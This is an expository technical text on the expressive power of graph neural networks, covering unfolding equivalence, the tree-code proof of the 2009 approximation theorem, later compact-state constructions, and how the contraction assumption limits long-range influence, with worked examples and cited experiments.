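For connected graphs, it is enough that no two nodes in the same graph share a label. Every node then occurs in the unfolding tree of n, and its label identifies it wherever it occurs. One can rebuild the graph from the tree by drawing one node for each label and an edge wherever one label occurs directly below another. If (G, n) and (H, m) have the same tree, they are therefore the same graph with the same chosen node, so every function that does not depend on how a computer stores the nodes preserves unfolding equivalence.

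If the domain includes disconnected graphs, Corollary 1 holds only under its strict reading, and few domains meet that reading's condition. A domain violates the condition if it contains both a graph and the same graph with one component deleted, since the labels of the remaining nodes occur in both. D'Inverno and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorem by admitting only connected graphs, arguing that a node's output cannot depend on parts of the graph it cannot reach.

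The limit applies to outputs at single nodes, including the 2009 network's outputs for whole graphs, which it takes from one designated node. A readout that pools the states of all nodes receives information from every component.

### Can one add the missing information?

In the 2009 paper, Scarselli and colleagues describe two exceptions to what the network can compute. It cannot tell some nodes apart because of symmetries in the graph, and in a disconnected graph, a node's output cannot take account of the other components. The abstract mentions only the first exception, as "particular patterns of symmetries". Scarselli and colleagues argue that neither is a real limitation, because whoever prepares the data can add the missing information to the graph.

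This is convincing for disconnected graphs. Adding a hub, a new node with its own label that is joined to every other node, makes the graph connected. The hub has as many neighbours as there were original nodes, so node 1 no longer has the same unfolding in a triangle as in a pair of triangles. The hub adds little computation, and adding it requires no knowledge of the task.

Adding the same hub to the unlabelled six-node ring and to the unlabelled pair of triangles still leaves every ring node unfolding-equivalent to every triangle node. In both graphs, the hub has six neighbours, and every other node is joined to the hub and to two nodes like itself.

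A graph neural network can distinguish unfolding-equivalent nodes only if someone adds new labels to them. The labels could give the number of triangles through each node, but another program would have to count the triangles first. Arbitrary or random labels need no such program, but D'Inverno and colleagues note that they usually lead to overfitting. The defence is therefore correct about what a network could represent on a suitably enriched graph, but part of the work would be done in preparing the data.

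### "Most of the practically useful functions"

Unlabelled graphs are a hard case for the paper's summary of F(D), because the ring and the two triangles alone exclude many familiar functions besides the test for connectedness. The shortest cycle has six nodes in the ring and three in the pair of triangles. Two colours are enough to colour the ring so that neighbours always differ, but not a triangle. The node furthest from a given node is three steps away in the ring and one step away in a triangle. A function that computes any of these properties gives different values at equivalent nodes, so it lies outside F(D) if D contains both graphs.

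Different nodes can have the same unfolding tree even in labelled graphs. The hydrocarbons decalin and bicyclopentyl each have ten carbon and eighteen hydrogen atoms. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. In both molecules, two carbons are bonded to each other and to two further carbons each. Four other carbons are each bonded to one of that pair and to one of the remaining four, which are themselves bonded in two pairs. The hydrogens are attached in the same pattern in both molecules, so with the chemical elements as labels, every atom in one molecule has a counterpart in the other with the same unfolding tree. The network therefore cannot compute ring size here, although a chemist would certainly count it among the useful functions.

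The phrase has some support, because ties are rare in random graphs. As the previous section described, colour refinement separates all the nodes of almost every large graph, even without labels. Because the theorem guarantees approximation in probability, this gives a positive result for functions outside F(D). Let P be the uniform distribution over unlabelled graphs with n nodes, for some large n. Any function that does not depend on the numbering of the nodes can be made to preserve unfolding equivalence by changing its values on the few graphs with ties. The changed function is in F(D), so by the theorem some network approximates it. That network also approximates the original function, except with a probability only slightly above the share of graphs with ties.

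How much error the restriction causes therefore depends on P. Every network has to give the same output for the nodes of the ring as for the nodes of the two triangles. If P gives each of these two groups a probability of 10%, every network's answer to "does this node lie on a triangle?" (1 for yes, 0 for no) is off by at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 10%.

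## How does the proof fit a whole neighbourhood into one number?

Scarselli and colleagues prove the positive half of the 2009 theorem by constructing a network in which each node's state is a single real number. The transition function encodes the node's unfolding tree in the digits of that number, and the output function looks up the correct output for that tree.

### From infinitely many inputs to finitely many graphs

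The proof first reduces the problem from a possibly infinite domain to a finite one. The network is allowed to fail on inputs with total probability up to λ, so the proof can discard graphs with more than N nodes, for some large N, and graphs with labels beyond some bound. The remaining graphs have finitely many structures, but their labels can still take any value within the bound.

The proof next divides the range of label values into small cells and treats all values in a cell as equal. If the labels lie between 0 and 1 and the cells are 0.01 wide, a label of 0.374 falls into cell 37. Two graphs with the same structure then count as one graph if their corresponding labels fall into the same cells, and the cell numbers become that graph's labels. This leaves finitely many graphs with integer labels.

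The target may be discontinuous, but it is measurable, so by Lusin's theorem it is continuous on a set of inputs whose probability is as close to 1 as we like. On that set, if the cells are small enough, trees that round to the same integer-labelled tree have nearly the same target value. One value per integer-labelled tree is therefore accurate enough.

The network has to do the rounding itself, because it receives 0.374 and not 37. As with the threshold in the previous section, its continuous functions return wrong values in a thin strip at each border between two cells, but the strips can be so narrow that they contain very little probability. (If a label value with positive probability lies exactly on a border, one can shift the cells slightly.)

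### One digit for each kind of neighbour

Trees of depth 2N − 1 are deep enough to separate any two inequivalent nodes in graphs with up to N nodes, so the network has to recognise only finitely many trees of that depth.

The state of a node n must record everything below the root of its tree. It can omit n's own label, because the transition and output functions receive that separately. Each different combination of the edge's label, the neighbour's label and the subtree below the neighbour is one kind of neighbour. Scarselli and colleagues give every kind its own positive integer k, with larger integers for deeper subtrees, and choose a small positive number γ. The code of a tree is

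code of T_n(d) = Σ γ^k, summed over all neighbours u of n

where k is the integer for the kind of neighbour that u is when its subtree is cut off at depth d − 1. If m_k is the number of neighbours of kind k, the code equals m_1 γ + m_2 γ² + m_3 γ³ and so on. It does not depend on the order of the neighbours, but repeats count.

With γ = 0.05, or 1/20, the code is a base-20 number whose k-th digit after the point is the number of neighbours of kind k. If a node has at most 19 neighbours, no digit carries over, so one can read all the counts from the code.

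The general argument covers other values of γ. Take two trees that differ below the root and subtract one code from the other. The result is a polynomial c_1 γ + c_2 γ² + …, whose coefficients are integers between −M and M, where M is the largest number of neighbours of any node. At least one coefficient is not zero. If c_j is the first of these, it is at least 1 in size, and all later terms together are too small to cancel it:

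|difference of the codes| ≥ γ^j (1 − Mγ − Mγ² − …) = γ^j (1 − Mγ/(1 − γ))

The right-hand side is positive whenever γ is below 1/(M + 1), so different trees have different codes. For larger γ, different trees can share a code. With γ = 1/2, for example, two neighbours of kind 2 contribute 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, the same as one neighbour of kind 1.

### The code of a three-node path

The smallest interesting example is an unlabelled path of three nodes, with γ = 0.05. All states start at 0, which is the code for a tree without branches.

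At depth 1, every neighbour is an unlabelled node with nothing below it, and this kind of node gets the integer 1. Each end of the path has one such neighbour and gets the code 0.05, while the centre has two and gets 0.10.

At depth 2 there are two kinds of neighbour. An end of the path has one branch below it, counting the one that leads back, and gets the integer 2. The centre has two branches, counted the same way, and gets the integer 3. Each end's only neighbour is the centre, so its code is 0.05³ = 0.000125. The centre's neighbours are the two ends, so its code is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

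| Depth of the tree | Code of an end | The same in base 20 | Code of the centre | The same in base 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.000125 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The network can compute these codes one level per round. In the first round, each neighbour contributes h(0) = 0.05. In the second, a neighbour with the state 0.05 contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, and a neighbour with the state 0.10 contributes 0.05³ = 0.000125. In general, h is a finite table that lists γ^k for every combination of labels and code that can occur. Codes for different depths never coincide, because they use different exponents, so the table always has a unique entry. (The only exception is a node without neighbours, whose code is 0 at every depth.)

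If the network replaced the code in this way forever, the states would shrink towards 0, where all nodes look alike. The states must instead settle at values that still identify the trees. One way is to choose a final depth and add up the codes of all levels up to it. With a final depth of 2, each end of the path has the state 0.05 + 0.000125 = 0.050125, and the centre has the state 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.105. In base 20, these are 0.101 and 0.22.

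These values are a fixed point if h(0.050125) = 0.0525 and h(0.105) = 0.050125. Another round then gives the centre 2 × 0.0525 = 0.105 and each end 0.050125, as before. The two states are about 0.055 apart, while their values of h are about 0.0024 apart. The map contracts because deeper trees have larger exponents.

The output function is a second table. For the path, it has one entry for the state 0.050125 and one for 0.105. The user may choose the output value in each entry freely, so the theorem can cover targets that follow no rule.

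### From tables to neural networks

A table specifies h and g only at finitely many points, but the theorem requires functions that are continuously differentiable everywhere. We can fill the gaps by keeping each function constant in a small interval around every listed point and letting it change smoothly in between. The constant intervals also ensure that a state that is slightly off still gives the right table entry.

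The last step replaces both functions with neural networks. The network that replaces h has to approximate its derivatives as well as its values. Otherwise, it could stay within 0.001 of h everywhere and still oscillate so steeply that nearby states move apart, and the rounds might then never settle. Hornik's 1991 paper also shows that a feedforward network with smooth hidden units can approximate a function and its derivatives at the same time on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

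If the network's version of h is off by at most δ and the rounds still contract with constant μ, each state at the fixed point is off by at most Mδ/(1 − μ). Each round adds an error of at most Mδ, from up to M neighbours, and multiplies the earlier errors by at most μ. With 19 neighbours and μ = 0.9, the bound is 190δ. For the network to reach the right table entries, δ must be small compared with the gaps between the codes.

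D'Inverno and colleagues reuse the tree code for layered networks. Each layer can have its own functions, and the states do not need to settle, so the state after layer k encodes the tree of depth k. One number per node is again enough. They expect that more numbers per node would make the code less complex and the functions that compute it easier to learn, but they don't prove this.

*Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) restates a related theorem by Grohe. For every n, a single layered network separates all nodes that colour refinement separates, on all graphs that have at most n nodes and whose labels consist of zeros and ones.

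### How many digits does the code need?

The following estimate is an illustration and does not come from the 2009 paper. It assumes μ = 0.9 and a single unlabelled graph with 20 nodes and no symmetries, in which all nodes have different trees from a small depth onwards. A depth of 19 is always enough for one graph of this size, and the code at that depth uses subtrees of depths 0 to 18. There is one kind of neighbour at depth 0 and up to 20 kinds at each of the other 18 depths, so the construction needs about 360 exponents.

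A node can have up to 19 neighbours, so γ must be below 1/20 for the codes to differ. Contraction requires a smaller γ. If K is the largest exponent in the codes for some depth, two different codes at that depth are at least roughly γ^K (1 − 19γ) apart. The corresponding values of h belong to the next level, so they differ by at most about γ^(K+1). Suppose h is constant over half of each gap between codes and follows a cubic curve over the other half. Its steepest slope is then three times its average slope across the gap. Since a node adds up as many as 19 contributions, the condition for contraction is

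19 × 3γ ≤ 0.9 × (1 − 19γ)

which means that γ can be at most about 0.012. The smallest codes are then near 0.012^360, or about 10^−690. The smallest positive number in double precision, the usual 64-bit format for scientific computing, is about 5 × 10^−324, so a computer would round these codes to 0.

Adding up the levels keeps the states from being tiny, but it does not solve the problem. A double-precision number has only about 16 significant decimal digits, enough for about the first eight of the 360 exponents. Storing all 360 would take about 690 decimal digits, or 2,300 bits, per state.

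This figure applies to one particular construction and is not a lower bound. If all 20 trees already differ at depth 2, the construction can stop there, with at most 20 exponents and codes no smaller than about 10^−38. Numbering the trees from 1 to 20 would give an even shorter code of 5 bits. The tree code is so long because it reserves a digit for every kind of neighbour in the domain, although each node has only a few of them.

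### Short random names

Later researchers have looked for shorter states and smaller networks that still separate everything colour refinement separates. Their results concern only the transition function, so if the target follows no rule, the output function still has to store a value for every tree.

In *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test*, Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022) construct a layered network for graphs with n nodes. Its states are bit strings of length roughly proportional to log n. By their account, earlier constructions needed states whose length grew in proportion to n. In the construction of Xu and colleagues, the number of weights could also grow exponentially with n. Morris and colleagues (2019) reduced that number to a power of n, but their weights depended on the particular graph. Aamand and colleagues need only a power of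 log n, and their weights do not depend on the graph.

The idea is to give each node a short random name in place of a readable description of its tree. The method is for unlabelled graphs, and in each round a node computes its new name in three steps:

1. It adds up its own bit string and those of its neighbours, position by position.
2. It multiplies each of these sums by a random integer, adds the products, and takes the remainder after division by a prime number F, which is at least 2n. The result is a number z between 0 and F − 1.
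3. It looks up position z in each of C log n random strings of bits. The bits it finds there are its new name.

All nodes use the same random numbers, so nodes that see the same collection of names always get the same new name. Nodes that see different collections can also get the same name by chance. Two different collections produce equal sums in any one position with probability at most 2/3, so they agree in all positions with probability at most (2/3)^(C log n). This is smaller than any chosen power of 1/n if C is large enough. The other two steps also have a small probability of failing.

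Storing the random strings would take at least F numbers. Aamand and colleagues avoid this by using strings that are only approximately random, whose entries a small network can compute as needed.

They also prove that the length of the messages cannot grow more slowly than log n. Their example is a graph of separate stars, each a centre joined to leaves, with sizes from 2 up to about √n. Colour refinement separates the leaves of stars of different sizes after two rounds, so the centre's messages to each leaf have to encode the size of the star. Distinguishing about √n sizes takes about ½ log₂ n bits.

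In experiments on sparse random graphs, Aamand and colleagues looked for the shortest names with which at least 70% of runs reproduced colour refinement without error. Their average length was about 3 log n. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 scientific publications, all 30 runs succeeded with names of 35 bits. The researchers simulated the calculation directly, without building or training any networks.

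### One number per node without a table

The 2009 transition function is in effect a lookup table, and nobody would expect training to find it. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) proves that an ordinary layer can also separate all trees with one number per node. The layer's activation function must be analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point) and not a polynomial. Sigmoid and tanh qualify. Almost every choice of weights works, so they can be random. The proof does not bound the number of bits the states need.

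*On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs* (Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas, 2024) gives a shorter proof than the 2009 one. Both proofs use a single sum to determine how many neighbours of each kind a node has. The 2009 proof does this with terms that are powers of a small number. The 2024 proof uses states that are linearly independent over the rational numbers, which means that no sum of them with rational coefficients is 0 unless all the coefficients are 0. The numbers √2, √3 and √5 have this property. If a node's neighbours have these states and their sum is 2√2 + √5, the node must have two neighbours with √2 and one with √5, because no other collection gives the same sum. This holds for any number of neighbours.

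The square roots of different primes can encode the labels at the start. Each layer then computes

x_n(t+1) = a(γ (N x_n(t) + Σ x_u(t))), summed over the neighbours u of n

where a is the activation function, N is the number of nodes in the graph, and γ is now an ordinary weight between 0 and 1. A node has fewer than N neighbours, so only its own state can have a coefficient of N or more. The number in the inner brackets therefore determines both the node's own state and the collection of its neighbours' states.

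These new numbers may no longer be linearly independent, but applying a makes them independent again for almost every γ. Any sum of the new states with fixed rational coefficients, not all 0, is an analytic function of γ that is not identically 0, so it is 0 for only finitely many γ between 0 and 1. There are only countably many choices of coefficients, so at most countably many values of γ make the new states linearly dependent. A random γ avoids them all with probability 1.

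On unlabelled graphs, Bravo and colleagues drop the factor N and start all states at 1. Almost any γ then works for separating nodes in graphs of every size, provided the arithmetic uses exact real numbers. This does not give one network that approximates a given target on all graphs, because the gaps between the states can become arbitrarily small as the graphs grow.

They tested this version with a sigmoid activation on 300 sparse random graphs and 300 scale-free graphs (in which a few nodes have very many neighbours), all with 50 to 250 nodes. For each collection, at least 44 of 50 random values of γ reproduced colour refinement without error on all 300 graphs. On random graphs of 50 to 3,000 nodes, the number of bits needed grew roughly in proportion to log n. This growth rate was observed and has not been proved as a bound, but the number of bits is far below the 2,300 that the 2009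 code needs for 20 nodes.

### What the choice of activation function changes

The most common activation function, ReLU, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is not analytic. Amir and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of finite size can separate all collections of neighbours if the states can be arbitrary real numbers. Such a network computes a function h made of finitely many straight pieces. If x − δ, x and x + δ all lie on the same piece, then h(x − δ) + h(x + δ) = 2h(x), so a node with neighbours at x − δ and x + δ receives the same sum as a node with two neighbours at x. The construction of Aamand and colleagues uses ReLU, but for a given n its states come from a finite set.

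Amir and colleagues also counted how often networks failed to match colour refinement on 600 benchmark graphs from TUDataset. Networks using any of three analytic activation functions, including tanh, always matched it, even with one number per node. ReLU networks failed on 17 graphs with one number per node and on 5 with 50 numbers, but on none with 100. On such data, using more numbers per node can thus make up for the choice of activation function.

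Analytic functions have a weakness too, because they can give almost the same sum for different collections of neighbours. For a smooth h, two neighbours labelled x − δ and x + δ give the sum h(x − δ) + h(x + δ). This differs from 2h(x), the sum for two neighbours labelled x, by about h″(x)δ², where h″ is the second derivative. The difference is of the order of 0.0001 when δ is 0.01, and a hundred times smaller when δ is 0.001. Amir and colleagues prove that no code that adds up one contribution per neighbour can avoid such distortion, even if it separates all collections. If labels are real numbers, nodes with different but similar surroundings can therefore have states that a computer rounds to the same value.

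*Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) reports experiments on this rounding with 32-, 64- and 128-bit numbers, counting two states as equal only if all their bits agree. Results for sigmoid and tanh were better at higher precision. The states of the ReLU networks already seemed to fit into 32 bits. More precision had a weaker effect for the exponential function, sinh and cosh. These functions grow so fast that they also risk overflow, which can make a state infinite or undefined.

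## What does the contraction assumption require, and what does it cost?

The 2009 network has a well-defined output only if its states settle at a unique fixed point. Scarselli and colleagues guarantee that they do by requiring each round of updates to be a contraction map. The requirement also lets them train the network with little memory, but it weakens the influence of distant nodes.

### Equations that depend on each other

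Two linked nodes are enough to make the state equations circular. Suppose each state is 1 plus w times the state of the other node:

x_A = 1 + w x_B

x_B = 1 + w x_A

With w = 1/2, the only solution is 2 at both nodes. Starting from 0 and repeatedly substituting the current states into the right-hand side gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approaches 2. With w = 1 there is no solution, because each state would have to exceed the other by 1. With w = 2 the only solution is −1 at both nodes, but the same procedure gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, which moves away from it.

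Banach's fixed-point theorem rules out both kinds of failure. Let F be the function that takes the states of all nodes and returns their states one round later. F is a contraction map if there is a constant μ below 1 such that

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ μ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y

There can then be only one fixed point, since F would leave the distance between two fixed points unchanged, although it has to shrink it. There is at least one, because each round moves the states at most μ times as far as the round before. These moves add up to a finite distance, so the states converge to some x*, and the error shrinks at a known rate:

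‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ μ^t ‖x(0) − x*‖

Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 131 rounds at μ = 0.9 and 20 rounds at μ = 0.5.

Whether F contracts depends on the graph as well as on h. In the hand calculation on the triangle with a tail, each neighbour contributed its label plus a quarter of its state. Node C has three neighbours, the most of any node, so each round reduces the largest difference between two sets of states to at most 3/4 of its previous size. On a graph where some node has four neighbours, the same h may not shrink that difference.

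### The linear and the nonlinear design

Scarselli and colleagues built two versions of the transition function. In the linear version,

h = A_(n,u) x_u + b_n, with A_(n,u) = μ / (s |ne[u]|) · Ξ

Here s is the number of components in a state, and |ne[u]| is the number of neighbours of u. One neural network computes the s × s matrix Ξ from the labels of n, u and the edge between them, and another computes the vector b_n from the label of n. If the first network ends in tanh units, every entry of Ξ lies between −1 and 1, so the absolute values in each column add up to at most s.

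This scaling makes F a contraction for all weights and all graphs. If the state of u changes, the state of each neighbour changes by at most μ/|ne[u]| times as much, measured by the sum of absolute differences. Since u has |ne[u]| neighbours, their states change in total by at most μ times the change in u's state. However, h can only be a linear function of the neighbour's state. The proof of the approximation theorem uses an arbitrary table for h, so it does not apply to this version.

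In the nonlinear version, h is an ordinary feedforward network, which could represent such a table but might not contract. Training therefore adds a penalty based on the Jacobian of F, the matrix of derivatives of the new states with respect to the old ones. The penalty is zero unless the norm of the Jacobian exceeds μ, and then it is proportional to the square of the excess. In most training epochs of the reported experiments, no column of the Jacobian exceeded the limit, and in the others usually only one to five did.

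The penalty encourages contraction but does not guarantee it, because it is computed only on the training graphs. Suppose a change in one node's state changes each neighbour's state by up to 0.09 times as much. If the node has ten neighbours, the total change is at most 0.9 times the original. In a new graph where a node has 20 neighbours, the total could reach 1.8 times the original, which is above the limit of 1 for a contraction.

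The choice between the linear and nonlinear versions made little difference in a test on small random graphs. The task was to find the nodes of a given pattern in graphs of 6 to 18 nodes, with some noise on the labels. The nonlinear version classified 87.3% of the nodes correctly on average, and the linear version 86.5%. A feedforward network given only a node's own label classified 77.2% correctly.

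### Gradients from the fixed point alone

Gradient descent requires computing how the error changes with each weight. Backpropagation through time, the standard method for repeated computations, stores every node's state at each round and works backwards through the rounds. With 131 rounds, it would store 131 states for every node.

At the fixed point, further rounds leave the states unchanged, so one copy is enough. Scarselli and colleagues use this in a method based on the Almeida–Pineda algorithm, which Pineda and Almeida developed for recurrent networks in the late 1980s. Let J be the Jacobian of F at the fixed point, and let c be the derivative of the error with respect to the states when one considers only the output function. The algorithm repeats

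z ← zJ + c

until z settles at c(I − J)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This z includes the effect that a change in a state has through all later rounds. Multiplying it by the derivatives of F with respect to the weights gives the part of the gradient that comes from the transition function. The iteration for z converges for the same reason as the iteration for the states.

In the two-node example with w = 1/2, raising w by 0.01 first raises each state by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The next round adds half of that, the round after it a quarter, and so on, for a total of 0.04. Solving the equations with w = 0.51 gives 2.041 for each state, up from 2, which agrees with this estimate.

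The formula is valid because the fixed point is a differentiable function of the weights. This follows from the implicit function theorem, which applies because contraction keeps the norm of J at or below μ, making I − J invertible. If h and g are continuously differentiable, the network's output is also a continuously differentiable function of the weights.

Without contraction, a small change in the weights can move the network from one fixed point to another. For example, two linked nodes that follow the rule x_n = tanh(3x_u + b) and start at −1 settle near −0.84 when b = 1.30, but near +1 when b = 1.31. The gradient at b = 1.30 does not predict this jump.

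### How influence fades with distance

*Gated Graph Sequence Neural Networks* (Li, Zemel and colleagues, 2015) shows how contraction weakens the influence between distant nodes, using a ring in which each node reads only the state of the node before it. If F contracts with constant μ, the derivative of a node's new state with respect to its predecessor's old state is smaller than μ. By the chain rule, the effect of node 1 on node t, which arrives t − 1 rounds later, is a product of t − 1 such derivatives, so it is smaller than μ^(t−1). With μ = 0.9, less than 0.9^20, or about 12%, of a change at one node reaches a node 20 steps away.

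Extra routes between two nodes do not help, because all the routes together make up the function F applied d times, which multiplies distances by at most μ^d.

A label can have more influence than a single change of state, because it enters the calculation anew in every round. Suppose changing the label of one node changes the states by at most ε in the first round. A node d steps away notices nothing before round d. From then on, its state changes by at most εμ^(d−1), then εμ^d, and so on, which adds up to at most

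ε μ^(d−1) / (1 − μ)

At μ = 0.9, this bound is 1.35ε for a distance of 20 and 0.02ε for a distance of 60. So the label's influence may stay substantial over 20 steps, but it must eventually shrink exponentially with distance.

### Why the theorem still holds for every μ

Under the 2009 theorem, the user can choose any contraction constant, even 0.01, and still approximate every measurable target that preserves unfolding equivalence. This is consistent with the fading influence because a faded signal is still nonzero, and the theorem does not limit the precision of the states or the steepness of the output function.

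Consider a network that has to report whether the far end of a path carries the label 1, when all other labels are 0. Let

x_n = Σ 0.45 (x_u + l_u), summed over the neighbours u of n

Each node has at most two neighbours, so the largest difference at any node falls to at most 0.9 times its previous value each round. If no node carries a 1, all states are 0. If the far end carries a 1, the state at the near end is about 0.000074 on a path of 20 edges and 0.0000000065 on a path of 40 edges.

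Now let g rise in a straight line from 0 at state 0 to 1 at state 0.000074, and stay at 1 above that. (Rounding off the two corners makes g differentiable.) This network gives the right answer at the near end of every path of up to 20 edges. On a marked path of 40 edges, its output there is about 0.0001, which is wrong. For the network to be right on paths of up to 40 edges, g has to rise about 11,000 times more steeply.

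The proof follows the same order, first discarding the graphs above some size and then constructing h and g for the rest. Its tree code stores deeper levels in later digits of the state, and g has to be steep enough to read them. Contraction therefore doesn't restrict which finite tables a network can store, but it does require a precise state and a steep g. The theorem doesn't measure how much precision or steepness is needed.

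### What one fixed network cannot decide

The fading does limit a single network that has to work on paths of every length. In the earlier comparison of two long paths, one of them marked at the far end, a fixed network's outputs at the near end approach each other as the paths grow. If the two answers must differ by a fixed margin, the network therefore fails once the paths are long enough.

The argument assumes that F contracts with the same μ < 1 on all paths, again measured by the largest difference at any node. Starting from 0, the first round produces states of size at most some constant C, because only finitely many combinations of labels occur around a node. Every state at the fixed point therefore has size at most C/(1 − μ), however long the path is. Within this range, the same ε bounds the first-round effect of the far label on every path. A continuous g is also uniformly continuous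 there, so nearly equal states give nearly equal outputs.

Measuring distance by the sum of the differences over all nodes leads to the same conclusion. The bounds may then contain a factor that grows in proportion to L, but μ^L shrinks faster than that factor grows.

The limit depends on g being continuous. In the example with the factor 0.45, if the arithmetic were exact, an output function that returns 1 for every state above 0 and 0 otherwise would be right on paths of every length. In double precision, the near-end state becomes indistinguishable from 0 at about 1,600 edges.

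### Stopping after a fixed number of rounds

Li and colleagues dropped the fixed point. Their gated network runs for a fixed number of rounds T and then applies the output function, so its states need not converge and its weights need not make the update a contraction. In each round, learned gates decide how much of a node's old state to keep and how much of the incoming information to add. Training uses backpropagation through time, which needs more memory than training the fixed-point model because it stores the states from all T rounds.

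The starting states now matter. A contraction erases their effect, so the 2009 network can receive information only through the labels in h, but the gated network can start from states that describe the question. To test whether node t can be reached from node s along a graph's arrows, Li and colleagues start s with the vector (1, 0), t with (0, 1) and all other nodes with (0, 0). A network that copies the first component along each arrow at full strength will put a 1 in that component for every node reachable from s. Node t is therefore reachable if it ends up with a 1 in both components.

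Copying at full strength isn't a contraction, so the mark does not fade. But after T rounds it has travelled at most T steps, so a fixed T replaces the gradual loss with a sharp cut-off, beyond which nodes have no influence.

Gates do not ensure that training can use these T steps. *Improving the Long-Range Performance of Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the gates help gradients flow from a node's last state back to its own first state. A gradient going to a distant node still passes through repeated matrix multiplications and tanh functions, so it can vanish or explode.

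*A Lagrangian Approach to Information Propagation in Graph Neural Networks* (Tiezzi et al., 2020) keeps the fixed-point equations but removes the separate iteration during training. It treats each state as a variable and each state equation as a constraint. Training then adjusts the weights and states together, using multipliers to penalize constraint violations. The states need to satisfy the equations only at the end of training, not after every weight update.

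### Weaker conditions for a fixed point

Other researchers kept the fixed point and looked for conditions that exclude fewer weights. Gu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Graph Neural Networks*, study the update

x_n = φ(W Σ x_u + b_n), summed over the neighbours u of n

where W is a learned matrix, b_n depends on the label, and φ never increases the distance between two numbers, as is the case for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. Let |W| be W with all entries replaced by their absolute values, and let λ(M) be the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M without negative entries. A unique fixed point exists, and repeated updates reach it, if

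λ(A) · λ(|W|) < 1

where A is the matrix of edges. For the triangle with a tail, λ(A) is about 2.17. If states are single numbers, the single weight w may therefore be up to about 0.46 in size. Requiring the largest difference at any node to shrink would limit it to 1/3, because of C's three neighbours. In this example the gain comes only from the way of measuring distance, and a contraction condition with Euclidean length also allows 0.46.

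The gain is larger on directed graphs without cycles, where λ(A) is 0 and every W is allowed. Information can then travel undiminished along a path of any length if the weight is 1. The limit from the path example does not apply, because there is no common μ below 1.

The condition is hard to enforce during training, so Gu and colleagues use a stricter one. After every gradient step, they replace W with the nearest matrix in which the absolute values in each row sum to at most κ/λ(A), for a chosen κ below 1. For activation functions such as ReLU, they prove that any network meeting the weaker condition can be rescaled to meet the stricter one without changing its output.

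Some later work still considers the restriction serious. *Transforming PageRank into an Infinite-Depth Graph Neural Network* (2022) also criticises the user's lack of control over how far information effectively travels. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) notes that restricting the weight matrices similarly restricts the possible fixed points.

Monotone-operator models require only that a unique solution exists, and they find it by a different procedure. *IGNN-Solver* (2024) gives the condition for a symmetric weight matrix Ŵ as all eigenvalues being at most 1 − m for some m > 0. Large negative eigenvalues are therefore allowed. For example, x = 3 − 2x has the unique solution 1, although repeated substitution from 0 gives 3, −3, 9 and diverges. Moving only a quarter of the way to the new value each time gives 0.75, 0.94, 0.98 and converges. In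 practice, the common parameterisation that *IGNN-Solver* describes removes some of this freedom by keeping all eigenvalues of Ŵ between 0 and 1.

*Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) lists other ways to guarantee a fixed point. Convergent graph solvers compute a separate linear contraction for each input graph. Energy-based models define the states as the unique minimum of a learned function. Subhomogeneous models, which the paper builds on, constrain the activation function instead of the weights. One suitable function is tanh(t) + 1.2, which keeps all states positive. Every round then contracts, whatever the weights, if we measure distance by the ratios between states rather than their differences.

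The guaranteed contraction constant for tanh(t) + 1.2 is 0.99, and at that rate a millionfold reduction takes about 1,375 rounds. Raising the shift to 1.603 lowers the constant to 0.499. Such a model has the same μ for graphs of every size, so if its output function is continuous, it too must fail on sufficiently long paths, even though its weights are unrestricted.

A fixed-point model can still react strongly to its input. If F contracts with constant μ, a small change of the labels can move the fixed point up to 1/(1 − μ) times as far as it moves the states in a single round. The factor is 10 at μ = 0.9 and 1,000 at μ = 0.999. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) converted a standard graph neural network for linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints) into a fixed-point model and found that the states became markedly more sensitive to the input as the rounds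 approached the fixed point. This supported the paper's theory that repeating a simple update can produce a complicated function. Contraction therefore restricts the model much less if μ may come close to 1 for difficult inputs.

### Experiments on long-range tasks

The number of rounds that trained networks run already limits how far information travels through the graph. Scarselli and colleagues found that 5 to 15 rounds were generally enough to approximate the fixed point. If the states start at 0 and the network stops after 15 rounds, a label 16 steps away from a node has no effect on that node's state, although the exact fixed point depends on it. Their pattern-finding task rarely needed such distances, because its graphs had at most 18 nodes.

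The gated network of Li and colleagues learned to find paths from a small number of training examples, while recurrent networks that read the graph as a sequence did very poorly. This supports using graph structure, but it is weak evidence about distance, since an example in their paper for a related task, tracing a ring, has only nine nodes. Gu and colleagues report that their implicit networks consistently captured long-range dependencies and outperformed the best other graph neural networks of the time. The fading bound is compatible with this result, since it allows considerable influence over moderate distances when μ is close to 1.

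Bourgerie and colleagues compared models with and without a guaranteed fixed point on the same tasks. Their model, SheafDEQ, has the guarantee. It multiplies each neighbour's state by a matrix that it computes from the states at both ends of the edge. Removing one normalisation step gives a nearly identical model without the guarantee. The Loop Transformer, which repeats an attention block for a fixed number of rounds, has no guarantee either. In the Sums task, nodes add up information along chains. In MNIST Terrain, they combine observations of pixels to recognise a handwritten digit, and in Coordinates they work out positions from pairwise distances. The table gives medians over five training runs.

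| Model | Guaranteed fixed point | Sums (squared error) | MNIST Terrain (accuracy) | Coordinates (distance loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit network of Gu and colleagues | yes | 0.130 | 76.1% | 0.028 |
| SheafDEQ | yes | 0.127 | 89.9% | 0.009 |
| SheafDEQ without normalisation | no | 0.128 | 91.1% | 0.014 |
| Loop Transformer | no | 0.140 | 95.7% | 0.006 |

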